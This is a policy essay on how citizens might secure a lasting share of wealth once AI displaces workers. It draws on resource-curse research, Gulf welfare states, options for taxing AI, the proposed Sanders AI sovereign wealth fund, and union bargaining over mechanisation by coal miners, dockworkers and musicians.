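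In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross tested whether this held outside the Middle East. Using yearly data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997, he found that countries with large fuel exports relative to GDP scored lower on a standard scale of democracy, after he controlled for other differences. Jay Ulfelder (2007) found that dictatorships with large resource incomes were less likely to become democracies in any given year.

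Oil states differ from other countries in many ways, though, and a researcher can't measure all of them. One remedy is to ask whether a country becomes less democratic as its own oil income grows. Silje Aslaksen (2010) did this and still found that oil harmed democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) did it over a much longer period, with data on 168 countries going back to 1800, which let them observe many countries before oil was found there. They found no tendency for oil to produce dictatorship, and in many versions of the analysis more oil went with slightly more democracy.

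Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the long period Haber and Menaldo studied hid a change in the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil. Governments then nationalised the industry and began to collect the money themselves, and in the same data oil became an obstacle to democracy from about that time. If this is right, the danger comes from money that goes straight to the government, which is a reason for caution about state ownership of AI companies.

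Smith and Waldner are more sceptical. They argue that the curse is found overwhelmingly in the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that it disappears once researchers correct for the unusual way the small Gulf states survived to appear in the data. Elsewhere the record is mixed. Latin American oil producers have become democratic since the early 1980s, and Mexico and Indonesia both ceased to be dictatorships at the end of the last century. Smith and Waldner also find signs that oil has recently helped some new democracies to last.

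It seems safe to conclude that oil money doesn't reliably destroy democracy but has helped some dictators stay in power. Whether those dictators share the money is a separate question.

### Why some oil dictators are generous

Eibl notes in *Why are there different welfare states in the Middle East* that the Arab Gulf regimes, which have plenty of oil and few citizens, have all built generous welfare systems. Their citizens have little or no say in who governs. This appears to be the clearest case of rulers paying people they don't need.

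*From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog 2023) compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were very poor around 1970, had a single ruler for decades afterwards, and received a little over $8,000 per person in annual resource income between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell from 263 to 109, and the president's circle kept most of the money.

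Oman had oil money for several years before its people received much of it. Sultan Said spent 75 percent of his 1968 budget on defence, 1.3 percent on health and 0.8 percent on education. He told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people". By then a rebellion in the southern region of Dhofar had become a Marxist movement that wanted to take over the whole country. In 1970 a second group attacked the army in the north, and the sultan's son Qaboos overthrew him with British help. Qaboos and the British both thought that development would prevent a revolution. The number of children in school rose from 750 in June 1970 to 10,000 by the end of the year, and the number of schools from 3 to 68 by 1973. Military spending kept growing too, because there was enough oil money for both development and the military.

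To see whether this was typical, Eibl and Hertog looked at countries around the world where an organised mass movement had posed a substantial threat to the regime. They compared each one with a weighted mix of countries that had followed a similar path until then but had faced no such threat. In oil-rich countries, secondary school enrolment ended up 15 percentage points higher over the 15 years after the threat began, and inequality in health care and education fell. Results for primary schooling were mixed. Purely separatist movements had no such effect, and neither did threats to governments without oil, which had less money to spend on winning people over.

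The Gulf monarchies are therefore some evidence that concessions can last, but poor evidence that rulers are generous to people they have no reason to fear. Oman's army had beaten the rebels by 1976. Under Acemoglu and Robinson's basic model, the payments should then have stopped, but child deaths kept falling for another three decades. Eibl and Hertog expected something like this, because taking a benefit away gives opponents a cause to rally around.

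That explanation still depends on rulers fearing a revolt. When protests spread through the Arab world in 2011, Qaboos promised 50,000 new government jobs, and the Saudi king announced some $130 billion in extra spending. Cordella and Onder (2020), in *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence*, find that sharing a large part of oil wealth can prevent conflict but sharing a small part can trigger it, so a ruler who fears a revolt has reason to share either a lot or nothing. A ruler with AI surveillance and automated police might not fear one.

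In the Gulf, who receives state benefits depends very little on who does the work. Nearly nine in ten residents of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are foreigners, who do most of the work in private companies but receive few of the benefits. Citizens receive free services and comfortable government jobs, even though the economy could manage without the work many of them do. The rulers need foreign workers as a group but can deport any individual who causes trouble, and useful workers don't get a share of the country's wealth unless they can also organise and stay.

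Norway found oil in 1969 and is democratic and generous. It already had decades of stable democracy and a competent civil service, which probably explains why the oil money didn't corrupt its politics. But Norwegians never stopped working. Around half of them belong to unions, and the state still taxes their wages. Norway's experience suggests that good institutions can survive a large inflow of money, which matters for anyone who wants to build institutions early. Neither Norway nor Alaska, which pays its residents a dividend from oil money, shows whether such institutions would survive the loss of most jobs.

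### Would a state that taxes AI be a rentier state?

Kulveit and colleagues argued that a government that relied on taxes from AI profits would, like an oil state, have little incentive to represent its citizens. Goldstein and Salib reject that comparison in *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026).

Their first argument is that voters don't want to starve, so if AI displaces most workers, most of the electorate will demand redistribution, instead of only a poor minority. People who receive transfers will remain the economy's main customers, so companies will keep making what those people want.

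Kulveit and colleagues drew on the economist Hazem Beblawi's 1987 account of rentier states. Beblawi required a rentier state's money to come from abroad, writing that an internal rent, "even substantial, is not sufficient", and required that only a small part of the population be involved in earning it. A Gulf state owns its oil and needs only a few people to pump and sell it. A government that taxed privately owned AI would depend on the owners to keep producing and to pay, so they could withhold revenue much as strikers do today.

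Goldstein and Salib are right about Beblawi, but their correction is less reassuring than they suggest, because the people who could withhold revenue are the owners of AI. If a handful of companies own it, only they will have leverage over the government, and they will probably use it to resist the taxes that pay for transfers. An American AI company may also earn much of its income from foreign customers, and it might need very few people to do so. Taxes on that income would draw on money from outside the domestic economy.

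Some evidence also comes from domestic, privately owned resources. Ellis Goldberg, Erik Wibbels and Eric Mvukiyehe (2008) studied American states back to the late 1920s and, as Smith and Waldner report, found that states with more oil and coal income had lower taxes and less competitive elections for governor. Those states stayed democratic, so the effect was much milder than in Beblawi's examples, but it didn't require foreign money or state ownership.

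Goldstein and Salib accept that much depends on who owns AI. Politics might look very different if the government owned one dominant system, if a few companies competed, if cheap models were widely available, or if AI agents owned themselves. They add that tax policy partly determines ownership, because people who receive generous transfers can buy shares. The state would then depend on a broad group of owners and have reason to treat them well. This arrangement could be stable once it existed, but the transfers have to come first. Their argument can therefore be read as a reason to secure transfers early, while voters can still insist on them.

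Goldstein and Salib also think broad ownership may not be essential. In selectorate theory, a model from political science, leaders stay in power by satisfying the people whose support they need, which in a democracy means about half the voters. Goldstein and Salib argue that if one private company owned all the AI, voters would find it "politically easy" to expropriate the company or regulate it heavily, because its owners would be a tiny minority.

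This works only if the minority has no better option than to obey. In the worked example of a coup, rich people facing high taxes overthrew the democracy unless they would lose more from the attempt than from the taxes. A company whose systems ran the ministries and the army would lose much less from an attempt than a nineteenth-century landowner did. Goldstein and Salib concede that elites would have no special reason to agree to transfers if the risk of revolution fell to zero, though they doubt it will. One reason they give is that AI agents might have their own goals and little property, and want transfers too. Rulers might then have to share with the AI agents, but it isn't clear why they would share with anyone else.

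### Are existing welfare programmes enough?

Matt Bruenig, who writes about welfare policy, thinks the search for new ideas is a distraction. He separates AI's direct effects, such as what it does to schools, from its effects on who gets how much income. He argues that nobody can plan for the direct effects because nobody can predict them, but that income distribution is a familiar problem that the most boring social democratic policies will handle perfectly well.

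Automation might make those policies easier to defend. As The Argument points out, the usual objections to generous benefits are that the country can't afford them and that they discourage work. Both weaken if machines produce plenty and employers need fewer people. A new universal programme would need its own rules and staff, and The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* warns that its design would be complex and politically contentious.

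This is convincing as a claim about administration, since a government that can pay a pension to every 70-year-old can also pay an income to every 30-year-old. But the United States would need to change its rules, because much of its help for working-age adults depends on their having a job or having recently lost one. Unemployment insurance usually runs out within six months, and the tax credit for low-paid parents goes only to people with earnings.

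Bruenig's tools also work only if a government wants to use them. The Argument predicts that elections will give politicians strong reasons to share the gains, but only if American democracy survives. The case for acting early concerns whether it will, so someone can agree with Bruenig about which benefits to pay and still worry about whether they will last.

### Non-workers who depend on workers

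The most plausible explanation is that workers who still have leverage protect today's non-workers. Pensioners used to work, and most of their children work now. Workers expect to need pensions themselves, pay most of the taxes that fund them, and would be furious if a government stopped paying them. Governments fund schools partly because parents vote and partly because employers and governments will need the children later. Poor families on AFDC, who had the weakest ties to the working majority, lost their entitlement.

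On this reading, we can learn little from existing programmes about a world in which hardly anyone works, because workers have always backed those programmes. The rival view is that votes and policy feedback are the main protection for programmes, and that the value of people's labour matters little. Pierson's evidence supports this view, since programmes survived while unions collapsed. But employers still needed workers in the 1980s, whether or not those workers had a union.

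Ageing will help to show whether votes or leverage from work determine who receives transfers, because it makes workers scarcer and pensioners more numerous at the same time. The OECD projects that the number of people over 65 per 100 of working age in South Korea will rise by almost 50 by 2050. Korean workers should be able to hold pensions down if leverage matters more, whereas pensions should grow at their expense if votes do. So far, the evidence from rich countries favours votes, since governments have mostly protected current pensioners and cut the future pensions of people who are now working. But those workers may not have noticed the cuts, as people who were 45 in 1983 perhaps did not.

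A slump in oil income would test whether Gulf monarchies pay benefits only out of fear of unrest. Deeper cuts for the citizens least able to protest would mean that fear is still the reason, while equal protection for every citizen through a long slump with little protest would mean that custom or loyalty also matters.

The most direct evidence will come from the first large group of people who lose their jobs to AI and don't find new ones. A legislature may well grant them an income in the first year, when they are angry and their former colleagues are frightened. Stronger evidence would be payments that still kept pace with average incomes ten years later, without a work requirement, after most recipients had lost touch with anyone an employer still needed.

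## Choosing between cash, services, public funds and shares

Today's pensioners can rely on workers to defend their incomes. After automation, hardly anyone would have work to withhold, so people would need a claim that somebody still has to honour. The main proposals differ in who would have to honour it.

Trammell and Ho rank the proposals by how much control they give citizens over capital. A universal basic income gives the least, because citizens influence the companies that pay for it only by voting for politicians who can tax and regulate those companies. With a public wealth fund, the state also votes as a shareholder. Universal basic capital lets citizens vote their own shares and collect their own dividends. Citizens would have the most control if, as Trammell and Ho imagine, machines had devices that let each citizen switch off the ones he or she owns.

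They admit that control has more than one dimension. An elected government that used its fund's votes aggressively might give citizens more say over companies than millions of small shareholders acting separately. Their order also leaves out services, though services depend on the state in much the same way as cash does.

| What people get | Who could stop it | How it could shrink gradually | If companies move abroad |
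|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income | The legislature | Payments lag behind growth | Tax revenue falls |
| Public services | The legislature, or the ministry in charge | Waiting lists grow and quality falls | Buildings stay, but tax revenue falls |
| Public wealth fund | The government, or a foreign state where the assets are | Companies issue new shares, or politicians divert the income | The fund keeps its shares |
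| Universal basic capital | A government that seizes or heavily taxes the shares | People sell, or companies issue new shares or stop paying dividends | People keep their shares |
| Machines with off switches | Whoever can seize the machines or disable the switches | Companies build new machines without switches | Switches may not work on machines abroad |

### Cash and services

A legislature could abolish a basic income quickly, but it would find it easier to let the payment fall behind average income. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, warn that a fixed payment would soon become irrelevant in a fast-growing economy, and that owners of capital would have reason to lobby against linking it to their returns. Suppose the payment starts at 20 percent of average income and then rises only with prices. If the economy grows by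 18 percent a year, as it eventually does in one of Korinek and Suh's scenarios, the payment will be worth less than 4 percent of average income after ten years. Thatcher's change to the British pension worked in the same way, but much more slowly.

Recipients could still buy as much food and clothing as before, but they would struggle to buy things machines can't make more of, such as land near a city, because everyone else would have more money to bid with.

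Services protect people from rising prices, because a person with a right to a flat or an operation still gets it when its price goes up. People also can't sell a school place or borrow against it. But a government can cut a service unannounced by letting waiting lists grow, and users may find it hard to prove that a hospital has got worse. Nurses and teachers can strike to defend services, but only until machines can replace them.

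Services also give the state more power over individuals than cash does. People who depend on one ministry for food, housing and medicine have to stay on good terms with it, while cash lets them go to another shop. Services therefore seem best as a supplement to cash, for things whose price might rise sharply.

### What governments could tax

Cash payments and most services depend on taxes, and governments now get much of their tax revenue from wages. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) describes how the source of revenue might have to change twice.

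In Korinek and Lockwood's first stage, machines do most of the work but people still consume most of what the machines produce. As capital's share of income approaches 100 percent, the most a wage tax can raise approaches zero as a share of output. They would then rely mainly on taxing consumption. For example, suppose someone has $1 million and no wages, and spends it all. If a consumption tax adds 25 percent to prices, the money buys $800,000 worth of goods and the government gets the other $200,000. A one-off levy of 20 percent on the fortune would have the same effect. A consumption tax at a constant rate therefore taxes existing wealth without discouraging investment, because people who save now pay the same rate when they spend later.

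A tax on spending takes a larger share of income from poor people than from rich people, because poor people spend more of their income. If most citizens live on transfers, the tax also takes back part of what the government has just paid them. The net revenue then has to come from capital owners' spending, which they can postpone or do in another country.

In the second stage, AI systems use a growing share of what they produce to build more AI, leaving a smaller share for people to consume. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing these systems to harvesting, because taking too much now leaves less for later, but people benefit only if they take something eventually. In a simple version of their model, the best yearly tax on AI capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at about 4 percent. The tax applies to the stock of capital, so if the stock earns 10 percent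 a year, the tax takes two-fifths of that income and the stock can still grow by 6 percent. The model assumes that people are still able to collect the tax.

Korinek and Lockwood favour taxing robots and computing power only in the second stage, because taxing them earlier would discourage useful investment. In the first stage, they would allow a tax on tokens, the units of text that AI models process, if it applied to consumers and not to businesses. They also want governments to tax rents heavily at every stage, meaning profits beyond what was needed to attract the investment. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) cites research finding that existing tax codes favour capital over labour so much that firms install machines which cut the payroll without making the economy more productive.

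Growiec and colleagues ask which of these policies would permanently reduce inequality. They work out the long-run outcome of a simple model, without simulating an economy or estimating amounts. In the model, output comes from physical capital (including chips and robots), human thinking and AI software. AI remains a tool in the first scenario, takes over some essential tasks in the second, and takes over all of them in the third. In the first two, inequality rises for a time, then falls back towards today's level because human thinking stays scarce. In the third, hardware is scarce but human thinking no longer is, so nearly all income goes to the owners of hardware.

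The policies rank in much the same order in every scenario:

- Universal basic capital narrows the gaps in both ownership and income.
- Taxes on capital or computing power that fund a basic income narrow the gap in income but leave ownership as it was.
- Taxes on consumption, land or energy do the same less strongly or less reliably.
- A tax on AI software, such as a token tax, may help a great deal at first but has no lasting effect, because software is easy to copy and ends up earning almost nothing.

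The last result is doubtful because Growiec and colleagues also describe an AI industry in which a few companies dominate and natural monopolies form. A monopolist can keep charging for software after copying it has become free, and a government could keep taxing the profits.

Growiec and colleagues also call a basic income neutral for inequality unless the tax behind it is redistributive, because an equal payment to everyone leaves the variance of incomes unchanged. But if two people have 10 and 30 and each receives another 10, the richer one goes from having three times as much to twice as much. Most people would call that less unequal, and inequality also falls by the relative measure defined earlier in the same paper.

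### When companies can leave

A country can tax companies only if they, their customers or their equipment are within its reach. Growiec and colleagues expect that without international cooperation, technology companies would use tax havens and internal transfers to avoid most taxes on capital. To limit this, they discuss basing each company's contribution on its domestic sales, so that moving the head office wouldn't reduce it. They also discuss taxing land, which can't move, or electricity, which existing meters already measure. But less than 5 percent of income today comes from natural resources, so taxes on them couldn't replace taxes on wages any time soon.

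Growiec and colleagues also discuss an idea in *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), from the AI Futures Project. Countries would cap the number of robots and chips, auction permits to build them inside special economic zones, and pay out the proceeds as a "Citizen's Dividend". Companies would have to pay before building anything, which is harder to evade than a tax on later profits. But countries would have to agree on the cap, and one that refused could attract the whole industry.

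Shares are safer than taxes if a company moves abroad, because shareholders are still entitled to dividends. Trammell and Ho count this as a major advantage of both public funds and universal basic capital. It also makes shares the only realistic claim on AI profits for most countries, which have no large AI companies to tax but can buy foreign shares, as Norway's fund does. The claim still depends on a foreign government and its courts respecting it. In 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. They had a strong reason, but the freeze shows how easily a state can lose the use of assets that another state controls.

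### The Sanders bill

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which U.S. Senator Sanders introduced in June 2026, is the most detailed proposal for a public fund. It would cover companies with over $200 million in yearly receipts from AI data centres, AI chips and other hardware, large AI models, or advanced robotics. Companies that also do other business would have to split off the AI part within 90 days. Each AI company would then issue new shares to the Treasury until the Treasury owned half of it.

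As American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains, a company with 100 shares would have to create another 100. Existing shareholders would keep their shares but own half as much of the company and receive nothing in return. The bill would also prevent the company from diluting the public's stake later. If it issued 20 more shares to its staff, it would owe the fund another 20. A company that paid too little would owe a stake of 60 percent instead of 50.

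The bill protects the public's shares much better than the public's income. It authorises Congress to spend 5 percent of the fund's value each year, less running costs, but Congress would have to vote for the spending and could choose between cash payments, health care, education, housing and the environment. A hostile Congress could leave the fund's shares intact and pay people nothing, so in that respect the dividend would be no safer than a basic income.

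It is also unclear where the cash would come from. The bill's payments are not meant to force the fund to sell shares, but fast-growing companies usually reinvest their profits instead of paying dividends. For the fund to receive $350 billion in dividends, which is 5 percent of $7 trillion, the companies would have to pay the same amount to their other shareholders, or $700 billion in total. The fund's managers could choose to sell some shares, but the public would then own less of the industry.

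Those managers would be seven commissioners appointed by the president from lists supplied by Senate and House leaders, with no more than four from one party. They would cast the fund's votes. Half the votes are enough to block a decision but not to pass one, so the commissioners would need others' votes to change a company's course. The fund's directors on company boards would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and solvency, even against other shareholders' interests.

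The American Action Forum, a free-market think tank, objects that politicians would use these seats for their own ends and that companies would compete for influence in the White House instead of for customers. It adds that directors with identical instructions at rival companies might end up coordinating the companies, even though the bill forbids this. These objections are reasonable, and they become more serious if workers lose their leverage, because the fund would give half the votes in the AI industry to appointees of a government that citizens might by then be unable to restrain.

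The bill would still treat a company that reincorporated abroad as American if its old shareholders kept more than half of it, or if its managers stayed mainly in the United States along with at least a quarter of its staff, pay, assets or income. Companies that do substantial business in their new home country would be exempt from these rules. Some analysts told The Center Square that the bill would drive AI companies offshore anyway. The rules would probably stop a company from avoiding the bill by reincorporating, but its best engineers could still resign and found a competitor in another country, leaving the fund with half of a declining company.

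Stanciuc (2026) reports a survey in which 69 percent of Americans supported making AI companies hand half their stock to a public fund. Congress has shown less interest. Sanders introduced a bill to require this on 18 June, and it was referred to the Senate Finance Committee the same day. BillTrack50 (2026) lists one sponsor and no action since. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the session ends in early January 2027, Sanders will have to introduce it again.

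### What $7 trillion would pay

Senator Bernie Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at current valuations and could pay everyone over $1,000 a year. That assumes a 5 percent payout. At a more cautious 4 percent, the fund would pay out $280 billion a year, or roughly $820 for each of about 342 million residents.

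Nobody can live on $820. A person living alone needs about $16,000 a year to reach the official poverty line, and a family of four needs about $33,000, or $8,250 per person. The table shows how large the fund would have to become, assuming today's prices and population. The growth rates are after subtracting inflation and the yearly payments.

| Yearly payment per person | Fund needed | Years at 5% growth | Years at 10% | Years at 20% |
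|---|---|---|---|---|
| $820 | $7 trillion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $8,250 | $71 trillion | 47 | 24 | 13 |
| $16,000 | $137 trillion | 61 | 31 | 16 |
| $30,000 | $257 trillion | 74 | 38 | 20 |

If a fund holding half of each AI company were worth $137 trillion, the AI industry would be worth about $274 trillion, well above the total wealth of American households today. That valuation would be absurd in an ordinary economy, but less so if machines did nearly all the work. The fund could also grow faster than its initial holdings, because it would take half of each new AI company that passed the $200 million threshold.

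People who lost their jobs in the first ten years would need something else. A basic income of $16,000 for everyone would cost about $5.5 trillion a year, around a sixth of current American output. This would require a very large tax increase, but a government could begin paying as soon as it collected the money. A cheaper version could pay only people without work.

Sanders's office also argues that if AI companies lose value, the companies, not the government, will bear the losses. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, so it wouldn't lose any invested money. But citizens would lose income, since a fund that fell by half could pay only $410 each. Alaska's dividend, which the bill cites as a model, has varied widely, from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025.

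Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, argues that AI companies differ too much from the industries behind most public funds for the comparison with Norway or Alaska to hold. Norway's fund certainly differs from the Sanders fund in one large way. Norway sells oil and invests the money in other things, so its citizens depend less on oil, while the Sanders fund would start with only AI-related companies.

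That might be sensible insurance for a worker, though it would be reckless for an ordinary investor. If AI replaces most jobs, the companies behind it will probably be worth far more. If it disappoints, the fund will do badly, but most people will still have their wages. The insurance would fail if AI replaced workers and the profits went to people or companies outside the fund, such as landowners or foreign firms. By Growiec and colleagues' reasoning, chips and robots are the most important things to own, and the Sanders bill covers companies that make them.

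### Other proposals from 2026

OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund and quicker safety-net programmes in April, Bloomberg Government reported in *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). The fund would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, including people who own no investments. AI companies would provide part of the initial money, and the fund would invest in a wide range of businesses. OpenAI also suggested shifting taxes from wages towards company profits, capital gains and automated labour. In *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI describes its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory".

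President Trump said in June that the public could become partners in the AI companies, which "would be a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). OpenAI would donate shares to a public fund under the plan described in Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026), while Anthropic was not taking part. A donation would avoid the legal fight that a compulsory transfer would cause, but the donor could decide how much to give and whether the shares carried voting rights. Vice President Vance said that Trump supports giving Americans a stake and prefers "pre-distribution" to handing out cash (Tom's Hardware, *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*). In October, Cameron still described an AI wealth fund as an idea under discussion.

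Anthropic has also proposed a sovereign wealth fund, and the Sanders bill quotes this proposal in its support. Fortune (2026) reported that the company published policy proposals in June alongside an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes first slowing job losses, with insurance for people who have to take lower-paid work and tax breaks for employers who avoid layoffs. He thinks long-term income support will probably be necessary if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour. He suggests a basic income, funded by taxing "relevant companies" or raising capital gains tax, and mentions universal capital accounts as an alternative.

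Amodei mentions a basic income and capital accounts but gives no tax rates or amounts. A basic income would depend on future governments continuing to tax companies like his, whereas a capital account would give people property that they might still have if those governments stopped.

### Shares that people own themselves

Citizens who own shares don't need Congress to vote for a dividend each year, and a government could take the money away only by openly seizing the shares or taxing the dividends at 100 percent. Share ownership is also more unequal than income or wealth. Growiec and colleagues cite Gini scores of 42 for American incomes before redistribution, 75 for wealth and above 90 for ownership of publicly traded shares.

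People could in principle use a basic income to buy shares. Trammell and Ho give some reasons why the state might provide shares instead. People used to living on wages may save too little, and only large investors can buy into some private companies. Trammell and Ho also suggest that concentrated ownership endangers everyone, because a few very rich people with fleets of drones could take political power, so each person who owns capital makes others a little safer.

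The danger with shares is that people will sell them. Russia gave nearly every citizen a privatisation voucher in 1992, and many people sold theirs cheaply because they needed money or didn't expect the vouchers to be worth anything. Growiec and colleagues therefore insist that people must not be able to transfer universal basic capital or accumulate other people's holdings. But a share that nobody can sell is still partly a government entitlement, since the government has to keep the register, enforce the ban and resist demands to lift it. It would also have to ban borrowing against future dividends, or people could trade their future income for cash without selling their shares.

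Companies could also reduce what the shares are worth to their owners. They might give citizens shares without votes, or reinvest profits for decades while people who need money wait. If a company doubles its number of shares by selling new ones to others, a 10 percent stake becomes 5 percent. Citizens lose voting power but not much money if investors pay a fair price, and they lose both if insiders get the new shares cheaply. The Sanders bill's rule on new shares could protect individual owners as well as a fund.

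A public fund can vote as a block, while millions of small shareholders will rarely vote together, so a fund protects people better against company boards. It also better protects them from selling their shares when they need cash quickly. Individual shares are the better protection against a government that turns on its citizens. A country could divide its stake between the two so that people wouldn't lose everything through a single decision.

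### Control over the machines

Dividends replace income from work but not the ability to strike. To replace that leverage, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors have suggested giving people control over AI resources. For instance, each citizen might hold a digital key to a small amount of computing power, which they could rent out or withhold.

Trammell and Ho take this further with off switches. The government would transfer ownership of valuable equipment to citizens and attach a device that lets the owner redirect the equipment, shut it down or even destroy it. They offer this mainly to illustrate the principle, and they acknowledge that putting such devices on critical infrastructure would be immensely risky, because a hacker who found one flaw might be able to shut down a whole country.

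Even if the switches worked perfectly, they would give people less power than a strike gives workers today. Most machines still can't run for long without workers, but computers can replace other computers. If citizens controlled 10 percent of computing power and switched it all off, the economy would lose roughly 10 percent of its computing, and owners of the rest would move the most urgent work to their own machines. Citizens would have more power if their switches controlled something with no ready substitute, such as the electricity supply to data centres, but a government would also have more reason to take those switches away.

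Citizens would also have to act together, because one person in 342 million switching off a tiny part of a data centre would have no noticeable effect. Their share would shrink quickly if it did not grow with the industry. Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power going into leading AI models doubles every six months. At that rate, a fixed stock that began as 10 percent of the total would be about 0.6 percent after two years. A law could require every new data centre to set aside a share for citizens, but someone would have to enforce it against the owners.

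## Securing a share through union deals and company pledges

American coal miners, dockworkers and musicians bargained over machines while they could still shut down their industries. Each group used that power to win payments that its leaders hoped would continue as jobs disappeared. Swedish and German unions sought ownership and control instead. These deals are the nearest thing to a test of acting before automation weakens workers' bargaining power, although all of them took place in economies that still needed most people's labour.

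### The coal miners' royalty

In 1945 the United Mine Workers proposed that coal companies pay 10 cents on every ton to fund miners' medical care. The companies refused that year and the next, and the miners walked out on 1 April 1946, according to e-WV, West Virginia's online encyclopedia. E&E News' *A battle victory for coal unions facing an energy war* reports 400,000 strikers. Coal ran the railways and heated homes, so President Truman seized the mines, and his interior secretary agreed with the union's president, John L. Lewis, to create a welfare and retirement fund. The first royalty was only five cents a ton, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Government Intervention in Coal Mining Seven Decades Ago No Justification for Pension*. A new contract in 1950 raised it to 30 cents, and by October 1952 it was 40 cents, Facing South reports.

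Lewis let the companies mechanise freely in return, because he preferred a smaller, better-paid workforce. Employment in bituminous coal mines, which produced most American coal, fell from about 416,000 in 1950 to 169,000 in 1960, while output fell by only about a fifth. The royalty paid for pensions and hospital care, but a man laid off at 35 after a few years underground got no pension.

Even miners who qualified had no right to any particular benefit. The trustees warned in their annual reports, quoted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), that they could change or end any benefit whenever they chose. They did so in the early 1960s, at one point cutting monthly pensions by 25 percent, and some miners went on unofficial strike. The royalty stayed at 40 cents until 1971, while consumer prices rose by about half.

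In 1974 the union won health care for life for retired miners, and in 1978 it made companies pay whatever the benefits cost instead of a fixed royalty. The change gave every company a reason to leave, even though it looked like a much stronger guarantee. Each departure gave the remaining companies more retirees to support, which persuaded others to go. By 1990 the health plans had a deficit of about $110 million.

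The union and the companies had agreed in 1988 to charge companies that left, but bankruptcy courts released many of them from paying. Lorraine Lewis, who ran the miners' funds, told Congress that the pension plan had billed departing companies for $4.3 billion and expected to collect $160 million (*Written Testimony of Lorraine Lewis*, 2019). She also reported that the plan had 81,500 pensioners, who received an average of $596 a month, and only 2,045 working miners. In its 2018 financial year, it paid out $614 million and took in $30 million from employers.

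### What the dockworkers sold

West Coast dockworkers had spent decades winning rules that made ships slower to unload. Each hold had a crew of eight men, four of whom rested at any time, and many loads could weigh no more than 2,100 pounds. By 1957 their union, the ILWU, saw that lorries and railways were taking cargo from ships. *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends* (Keesling, 1979) describes the union's decision to let employers "buy out the property rights" that these rules had given its members.

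The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) required the association's member employers to pay $5 million a year for five and a half years, on top of $1.5 million they had already contributed, for a total of $29 million. In return, they could use machines and smaller crews as they liked. The money would top up dockworkers' weekly pay if machines reduced their hours, and would fund early retirement. If it ran short, benefits would shrink in proportion. If dockworkers stopped work in breach of the deal, employers could withhold up to $13,650 a day.

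Employers also promised not to lay off any fully registered worker because of the machines, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* (1977). A man with 25 years' service could retire with a lump sum of $7,920.

The union probably settled for too little. FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront* estimates that the agreement saved the industry about $200 million by 1966 and that the fund would have returned about 15 percent of those savings, though wages rose too. The union also misjudged the timing. War shipments kept the docks so busy that hardly anyone needed the pay guarantee, and in December 1966, 8,726 longshoremen received the unspent money as bonuses of about $1,223 each. That year's new contract put $34.5 million into the fund over five years and raised the retirement payment to $13,000, but it dropped the guarantee. Containers then spread rapidly, and Waterfront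 Action reports that they cut the work on a ship from 11,088 hours to about 850.

In 1971 the dockworkers began a strike that closed the ports for 134 days. A 1974 supplement to the *Wage Chronology* lists the end of the mechanisation fund among their demands. The dockworkers won a new guarantee of 36 hours' pay a week for fully registered workers, with the employers' liability capped at $5.2 million a year. They also won a tax of $1 a ton on containers that other workers packed near the ports, but a federal judge struck it down three months later.

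Keesling's figures show that between 1960 and 1977, hours worked fell from 23.8 million to 12.0 million a year while cargo nearly tripled. The hourly cost of labour almost quadrupled while consumer prices doubled, but the labour cost per ton fell by a third. The union's workforce on the coast fell from 16,428 in 1958 to 11,401 in 1975, and employers and the union managed the decline by restricting recruitment.

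The remaining full-time registered dockworkers earned an average of $243,000 in 2024, according to the Pacific Maritime Association's *Contract Highlights*. They also still have the pay guarantee, for which the employers' liability was set at $50 million for 2023–24. But the fund that the union obtained in exchange for its work rules lasted only about 12 years. Dockworkers have done well since then because they can still close the ports, so their success is better evidence for keeping leverage than for selling it.

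### The musicians' recording ban

Musicians were unusual in that the records they made could replace them. A café that played records didn't have to hire a band, and talking films had already put thousands of theatre musicians out of work around 1930. On 1 August 1942 the American Federation of Musicians, led by James Petrillo, stopped its members from making records. Nearly every professional instrumentalist belonged to the union, so record companies had to rely on old recordings and on singers accompanied by other singers.

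Decca, which had fewer old recordings to sell, settled in September 1943. RCA Victor and Columbia held out until November 1944. By then Petrillo had refused President Roosevelt's request to end the ban. The companies agreed to pay the union between a quarter of a cent and five cents per record, depending on its price. The union used the money to hire musicians for free public concerts, so musicians who had lost work to records could benefit even if they had never recorded.

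Congress ended that arrangement in 1947, when the Taft-Hartley Act barred employers from paying into funds that a union ran alone. After a second recording ban in 1948, the companies agreed to pay into a trust run by an independent trustee. That trust still pays for free concerts, though its income fell sharply when people stopped buying discs.

### AI and automation contracts since 2023

The contracts that unions have won since 2023 mostly restrict how employers use machines. Few give workers a share of what the machines earn.

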